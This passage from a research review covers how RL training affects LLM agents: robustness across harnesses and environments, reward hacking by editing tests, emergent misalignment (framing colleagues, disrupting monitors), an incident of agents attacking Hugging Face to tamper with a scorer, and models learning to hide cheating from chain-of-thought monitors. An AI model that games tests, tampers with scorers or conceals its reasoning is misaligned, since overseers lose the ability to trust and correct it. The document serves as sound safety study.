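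On JobBench-Easy, a set of professional tasks, the smaller model scored 6.8 in Claude Code before training, 5.8 after RL in one harness and 14.8 after RL in 18 harnesses. The larger model showed the same pattern on the PinchBench benchmark, scoring 51.5 before training, 50.3 after RL in one harness and 59.8 after RL in 18. The drops of about one point may be chance, but in both cases 300 updates of RL in one harness, which helped elsewhere, brought no benefit in the new harness.

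Training in more harnesses barely lowered the score in the original one. On ClawGym-Bench, whose tasks resemble the training tasks, the larger model scored 59.8 in the original harness after training in that harness alone and 59.6 after training in all 18. In the new combinations, the model trained in one harness fell to 48.1 while the model trained in 18 scored 58.6, a gap that tests in the original harness alone would not have revealed.

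These new combinations are a fairly easy test because the agent had already encountered each part separately. In Claude Code, the larger model's advantage from variety on the same benchmark shrank to 3.6 points (49.6 against 46.0).

### How much variety an agent needs

Bai and colleagues also varied the number of training harnesses while keeping the amount of training fixed. On ClawGym-Bench, the smaller model scored 37.3 in new combinations of harness parts after training in one harness, 48.8 after three and 52.8 after a chosen set of 18. The three harnesses together covered every version of every part, so most of the gain came from seeing each version at least once. Training in a random set of 18 gave 47.9. Training in all 243 did worse than training in the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the test harnesses, probably because the agent had too little practice in each.

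Results also depended on which single harness was used for training. The main comparison used the plainest one, with ordinary tool names, full history and no prescribed way of working. The smaller model averaged 28.6 in Claude Code after training on that harness, between 32.7 and 36.1 after training on each of three others, and 37.2 after training on all 18. The best single harness had similar but unfamiliar tool names, decoy tools, cluttered results, a heavily shortened history and required planning. In Claude Code, it alone therefore gave most of the improvement that all 18 gave over the plain harness. The 18 had a clearer lead in the new combinations (40.9 against 35.8).

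The study also roughly compares RL with SFT. The researchers trained models in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and tested them in Claude Code. SFT used 12,800 recorded attempts three times each, and RL used about 38,400 fresh attempts. SFT scored slightly higher, 35.1 to 33.4 for the smaller model and 38.1 to 36.3 for the larger one. So with only one harness to learn from, RL didn't make the agent more robust than SFT did. RL across the 18 harnesses scored higher than both, at 37.2 and 41.2, but the researchers didn't try SFT across those 18.

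### Moving to a new environment

Moving an agent to a different environment is a harder test, because the task changes along with the tools and the prompt. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. The environments were online shopping, question answering with a search engine, crafting objects in a game, household tasks and a grid world.

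The 7-billion-parameter model gained 41 points on average in the environment it had trained in and 3.4 points in the others. Its score rose in 15 of the 20 transfers. The largest transfer gain was in shopping after training on search, where the score rose from 28.6 to 47.1. The untrained agent pasted the customer's whole request into the search box, while the trained one picked out the important details.

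The worst loss was also in shopping, where training in the grid world lowered the score from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had learned to depend on that list. Without it, the agent often chose invalid actions. This resembles prompt overfitting, except that the agent had come to rely on help rather than a format.

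Agents trained with RL in several environments, either one after another or mixed together, did well in all of them. An agent trained on shopping and then on crafting scored 82.5 in crafting, slightly above the 80.9 of an agent trained only on crafting, and its shopping score hardly changed (86.5 to 86.3). But training in a second environment could lower an agent's score in a third. An agent trained on crafting scored 38.3 in shopping, but only 23.0 after further training in the grid world.

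In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that RL in one environment lowered a model's score in another in 16 of the 18 transfers they report. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in shopping, household tasks, a simulated laboratory or Sokoban, and tested it in the others. They started from two versions of the model, one with a little RL in shopping and one with SFT on shopping, household and laboratory tasks.

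These starting points may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues' models had already trained in some of the test environments, so they had recently learned skills to lose. This can't be the whole explanation, because the version that had trained only in shopping also got worse at household tasks, falling from 25.8% to 10.8% after more RL in shopping.

SFT before RL had mixed effects. After RL on Sokoban, the shopping score fell by 56% without SFT but by only 11% with it. After RL on shopping, the score on Sokoban, which the SFT data didn't cover, rose by 2% without SFT but fell by 36% with it.

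Liu and colleagues noticed that agents lost less performance after training in environments with long descriptions and long tasks. This correlation is weak because it rests on only four environments, so they tested part of it directly. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details to what the agent saw, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page, without changing the tasks or rewards.

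Their percentage gains for the first starting model don't match the success rates they report, so the rates are safer to use. Across the 15 transfers they tested, average success was 23.2% before RL, 16.4% after ordinary RL and 19.2% after RL with irrelevant details, which means the details prevented about 40% of the loss. Like the messy harness, the irrelevant details may help because an agent has to find the useful information instead of relying on where it appears. They also report that agents kept more of their other skills if they reasoned step by step during RL.

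### Prompt sensitivity after supervised training

Training on varied prompts also helps SFT models, but they remain quite sensitive to prompt changes. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, using either one prompt template per dataset or several. They tested the models on 11 datasets from other kinds of tasks and measured how much the answers overlapped with the correct text.

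With one template, Llama-3.2-1B averaged 0.210 when each test dataset used the template on which the model scored lowest. With several templates, this worst-case score rose to 0.363, and Qwen3-0.6B's rose from 0.308 to 0.449. Gains were smaller in the larger models, and several of the methods lowered the worst-case score for Llama-3.1-8B. Under every method, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance.

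Training also worked less well when each update included all versions of an example than when each update used only one template. Updates calculated separately for different templates pushed 57% to 64% of the model's weights in conflicting directions. Training on the templates together produced a compromise between these updates rather than a solution that worked for every template.

They also tried two methods with extra training terms that reward consistency across prompts, one based on the same idea as Aissi and colleagues' term. Neither reliably beat plain training on varied templates. Both worked on the training data, but most of the effect disappeared on new tasks. The tests mostly required labels or short answers, so they can't show how sensitive an SFT-trained agent would be to prompt changes over dozens of actions.

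### Reinforcement learning or variety

Varied training seems to contribute more to an agent's robustness than using RL does. RL in a single harness or environment sometimes made agents do worse elsewhere than the untrained model, and training across more harnesses greatly improved the results without changing the reward or algorithm. SFT also became more robust when its demonstrations varied, as in Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiment.

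RL itself probably adds some robustness, since it changes the starting model less than SFT on someone else's demonstrations. It also adds some variety to training automatically, because the agent encounters the results of its own mistakes. But a developer can put mistakes into demonstrations too, and an agent can only make mistakes that its training environment allows. For example, if tool names never change during RL, the agent will not encounter a renamed tool in that training.

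To separate the effect of RL from the effect of training in many harnesses, researchers would need to train one model in four ways: SFT in one harness, SFT in many, RL in one and RL in many. The tasks, harnesses and number of attempts would have to match, and all four versions would be tested in a harness that none had seen. SFT should also be run on two sets of demonstrations, the model's own successes and a stronger model's, because a difference between the two results would suggest an effect of the data rather than the training method. None of these studies ran that experiment, though Bai and colleagues came closest. They tested three of the four combinations, but their SFT and many-harness RL runs used different harnesses. If SFT in many harnesses did as well as RL in the same ones, developers could get this kind of robustness without RL.

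## Reward seeking and the readability of reasoning

Unlike renaming a tool, training can change an agent's goal. RL strengthens whatever behavior earned the score, which is usually what the prompt asks for. When it isn't, the agent may learn to earn the reward in a way its designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. The film agent that guesses "Spanish" from the film's title is a mild example.

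### Fixing the program or changing the test

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a calendar program that counts 366 days in 1900 instead of 365. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The agent earns 1 whether it corrects the leap-year rule or changes the expected number in the test file to 366.

Suppose two of eight attempts correct the rule, one changes the test, and five fail. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. GRPO then gives all three passing attempts an advantage of +1.29, so the update doesn't distinguish the altered test from the real repairs.

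Cheating can even replace honest work. Suppose the agent tries to repair the program in 90% of its attempts and succeeds in 30% of those, while in the other 10% it changes the test and always passes. Most of its successes are honest, but the average advantage is −0.14 for trying to repair the program and +1.30 for changing the test. Wen and colleagues allowed for this exception in their theorem, where a flawed method gets the reward more often than a sound one. The difference almost disappears on easy bugs, where honest repairs nearly always work, so the pressure to cheat is greatest on hard tasks.

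Telling the agent not to touch the tests makes the first cheat less likely. But these numbers stay the same if the score doesn't depend on following that instruction, just as it didn't depend on following word limits.

An agent that changes tests may have learned only that trick. It may instead have learned to look for whatever raises the score, in which case it would probably find other loopholes in unfamiliar tasks. Or it may have learned to disregard what people want more generally, in which case it would probably misbehave even in conversations where there is no score to raise.

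### How far the cheating spreads

The widest of these changes is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour. Anthropic researchers tested for it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025). They told models about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in the prompt or through supervised training on invented articles and papers describing them. They then ran RL in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, where the cheats worked. In unrelated tests, models that had learned to cheat also pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged work. Training on the invented documents had not caused this by itself.

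Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's environments or Claude's weights, so it was unclear whether other models would behave the same way. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. The tasks were programming-contest problems with three working cheats, one of which was to exit the program with a success signal before any test could fail.

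In the prompt version, the instructions described the cheats and asked the models not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat under most settings. In the document version, training on about 70,000 invented documents taught the models about the cheats, but they hardly ever used them. RL then made cheating common in both Olmo models but not in either GPT-OSS model. As with the movie quote, RL needed some early successes to reinforce.

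The researchers gave the models six tests of misbehaviour. These are results from runs without a KL penalty:

| Model | Source of the cheats | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% | 1.3% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% | 0.6% |
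| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% | 2.0% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% | 0.9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% | 1.1% |

Two of the six tests account for most of the misbehaviour, so "broad" somewhat overstates its range. As a control, Golechha and colleagues ran the same RL with the cheats disabled. In the document version, Olmo 32B clearly misbehaved more than its control. The evidence is weaker for Olmo 7B, despite its higher scores, because its control also drifted towards misbehaviour.

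The documents also raised the average for Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B before any RL, which did not happen in Anthropic's experiment. Some of the apparent effect of RL in the document version may therefore come from the supervised training before it. The prompt version avoids this problem, and most models in that version still did worse than the controls on the two main tests.

GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, also learned to cheat during RL on a wide variety of coding tasks, without being told about the cheats beforehand. They then cheated more often on some unfamiliar tasks, but often stopped after the first trick they thought of. Their scores on Anthropic's six tests stayed close to zero. They seem to have learned a collection of tricks and a mild preference for using them, more than they changed in character.

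### Giving permission in the training prompt

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but misbehaved much less elsewhere. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

The likely explanation is that the same action means something different under different instructions, even though the reward is the same. If the prompt forbids changing the tests, RL rewards the agent for disobeying, and disobedience may carry over to other situations. If the prompt allows changing them, the agent is obeying, and it has less reason to behave badly when the permission is removed.

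Golechha and colleagues tried six prompt wordings with Olmo 7B, from requests to cheat to a warning that cheating is misaligned. The model learned to cheat under all of them, soonest when the prompt asked for it and latest when the prompt forbade it. Misbehaviour on the two main tests was highest with the permissive prompts, the reverse of Anthropic's result. The study therefore failed to reproduce the benefit of permission, but it is not good evidence that permission does harm, because each wording had only one run and rates were low throughout.

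The technique also works with SFT. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic cites experiments in which inoculation prompts prevented emergent misalignment, and others in which using them during RL reduced the cheating itself. It also found that the effect sometimes shrank with more passes over the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can also leave emergent misalignment in place but hidden until something in the context triggers it. For instance, a model that learned to cheat with permission might look well behaved until a user's prompt resembles the one from training.

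A prompt at test time can also change how much misbehaviour appears. Golechha and colleagues tried 24 different openings for the system prompt of an Olmo 32B model that had learned to cheat. Telling the model it was being tested reduced misbehaviour more than telling it to behave well. They tested only two models and the differences were small, but the result is a reason not to treat misbehaviour scores as fixed properties of the weights.

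### Supervised training on cheating

RL isn't necessary for any of this. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) used SFT to train models on invented conversations, many unrelated to computers, in which an assistant games the way its work is scored. The models then cheated in new kinds of task, and some also misbehaved more broadly. Earlier, Betley and colleagues had used SFT to teach models to write insecure code, and the models began saying that humans should be enslaved.

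Golechha and colleagues repeated the insecure-code experiment with Olmo 32B, and its average on the six tests rose by about 4 points, roughly the same effect they got from RL. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 had stayed well behaved outside their tasks after learning to cheat through RL, but SFT on insecure code made them broadly misaligned too.

So SFT may spread misbehaviour more readily than RL does. One possible reason is that SFT moves a model further from where it started, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments on forgetting. But writing insecure code and altering tests are different behaviours, so a fair comparison would use SFT on the cheating attempts the model produced during RL, then give the SFT and RL versions the same evaluations.

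### The motive behind the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR and the research organization Redwood Research examined the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the exercise's scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. According to METR (2026), they joined despite recognizing that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

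One would expect this from agents that had learned to pursue scores, but the investigation doesn't trace the motive to RL. Its agreed scope was the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The paper describing ExploitGym also gave the agents a reason to study the scorer, because they wrongly concluded from it that the scorer would fail them if they had clearly found an answer by cheating.

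The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate how the motives in such incidents arise from training and deployment. One way would be to test the model from just before RL in the same situation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes measuring, during RL, which training pressures make a trait more common. These measurements could show whether an agent's motive to score well arose during RL or was already there.

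### What happens to the written reasoning

Investigators could identify a motive only because the agents had written one down. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Monitoring the reasoning works only if it is readable and reflects what the model does next.

A reward for the final result does not require readable reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that in older RL from human feedback, nearly all the pressure on a model came from text that people had written or judged. RL on outcomes lacks that connection to human text and might no longer encourage readable reasoning, especially at larger scale. In an early example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning.

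Penalizing bad reasoning creates a different problem, which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated in March 2025. They penalized a model when its reasoning showed an intention to cheat, and it learned to cheat without writing about it. The calendar example shows why. Suppose the agent loses 1 point if its reasoning mentions changing the test:

| Attempt | Tests | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
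| Repairs the program | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Changes the test and says so | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Changes the test without saying so | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RL will strengthen silent cheating and reduce open cheating, because silent cheating gets the same reward as a real repair, while open cheating gets no more than a failure does.

Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that put pressure on the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible for scoring, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that scoring the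 reasoning, rather than RL in general, caused the change.

A little of this pressure may do no measurable harm. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let graders see the reasoning during some of the RL for several models, up to GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but said it would expect enough pressure to cause one. In an outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis.

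Reasoning can also stop matching behaviour when nobody penalizes the reasoning. Golechha and colleagues compared two Olmo 7B runs that differed only in the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point. Both cheated about equally often, but the model trained with the penalty much more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem and then cheated. It did this even though its prompt said its reasoning must match its output. Perhaps the penalty discourages long passages about cheating, which the original model would rarely write, more than it discourages the cheat itself, which may take one line of code. The researchers saw the same pattern in Olmo 32B but had too few runs to be confident of the cause.

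### Separating pretraining from reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, uses two indirect measures to separate the contributions of different training stages. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, because a model that can do this has less need to write down what it is doing. The second is how well it can control its written reasoning when asked, for example by avoiding a certain word, because a model with good control could in principle leave out incriminating thoughts.

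The two measures respond to different kinds of training. Models improved at solving problems without written reasoning as the base model got better at predicting text, and with some changes to the network's architecture. RL could increase their control over their reasoning, and so could training on model-generated text. Part of the expected loss of readability therefore comes from pretraining and would happen without RL. Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent, but they call both measures imperfect, and neither directly shows how often a monitor misses something.

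In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that models' control over their reasoning fell quickly with more post-training, the stage that includes SFT and RL. In two families of open-weight models, control rose with model size, but less so among the largest models. The newer result is only that RL *can* increase control, so both results may be right about the models they cover. One plausible reason for the difference is what the RL rewards. Training on instructions about form would give a model practice at controlling what it writes, which training on maths answers alone would not.

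### Rewarding honesty and readable reasoning

RL strengthens honesty and obedience just as readily when they are rewarded. Pyatkin and colleagues used RL to make a model follow rules about its output, and the effect of Shen's penalty for breaking rules carried over to new agent tasks. In Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, varied safety training with human feedback also prevented the misbehaviour from spreading.

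A better reward would change what the calendar agent learns. Suppose the developer scores each attempt with an untouched copy of the tests, so altering the tests earns nothing, and gives 0.5 to an agent that honestly reports it couldn't fix the bug. If eight attempts contain two repairs, two honest reports, one altered test and three other failures, GRPO assigns advantages of +1.51 to the repairs, +0.30 to the reports and −0.90 to the rest. The honest reports are now reinforced, which the refusals in Lv and colleagues' experiment never were. However, the developer must choose the 0.5 carefully, because an agent that can fix a bug less than half the time would earn more by giving up at once.

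RL can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that RL with verifiable rewards can do this early in training even when monitorability isn't rewarded, though the effect depends strongly on the training data.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, made it an explicit aim. Their training increases the mutual information between a model's reasoning c and its output y, which is

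I = E[ log₂( p(y|c) / p(y) ) ].

Mutual information here measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output. Suppose an agent repairs the program half the time and changes the test half the time. The mutual information is 1 bit if the agent's reasoning always makes clear which it will do, and zero if the reasoning reads the same in both cases.

In three models with deliberately degraded reasoning, this training restored most or all of the lost monitorability. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. The second result matters because mutual information alone doesn't guarantee readable text. An agent that began its reasoning with "Okay" before every repair and "Right" before every altered test would also score a full bit, but a person reading it would learn nothing.
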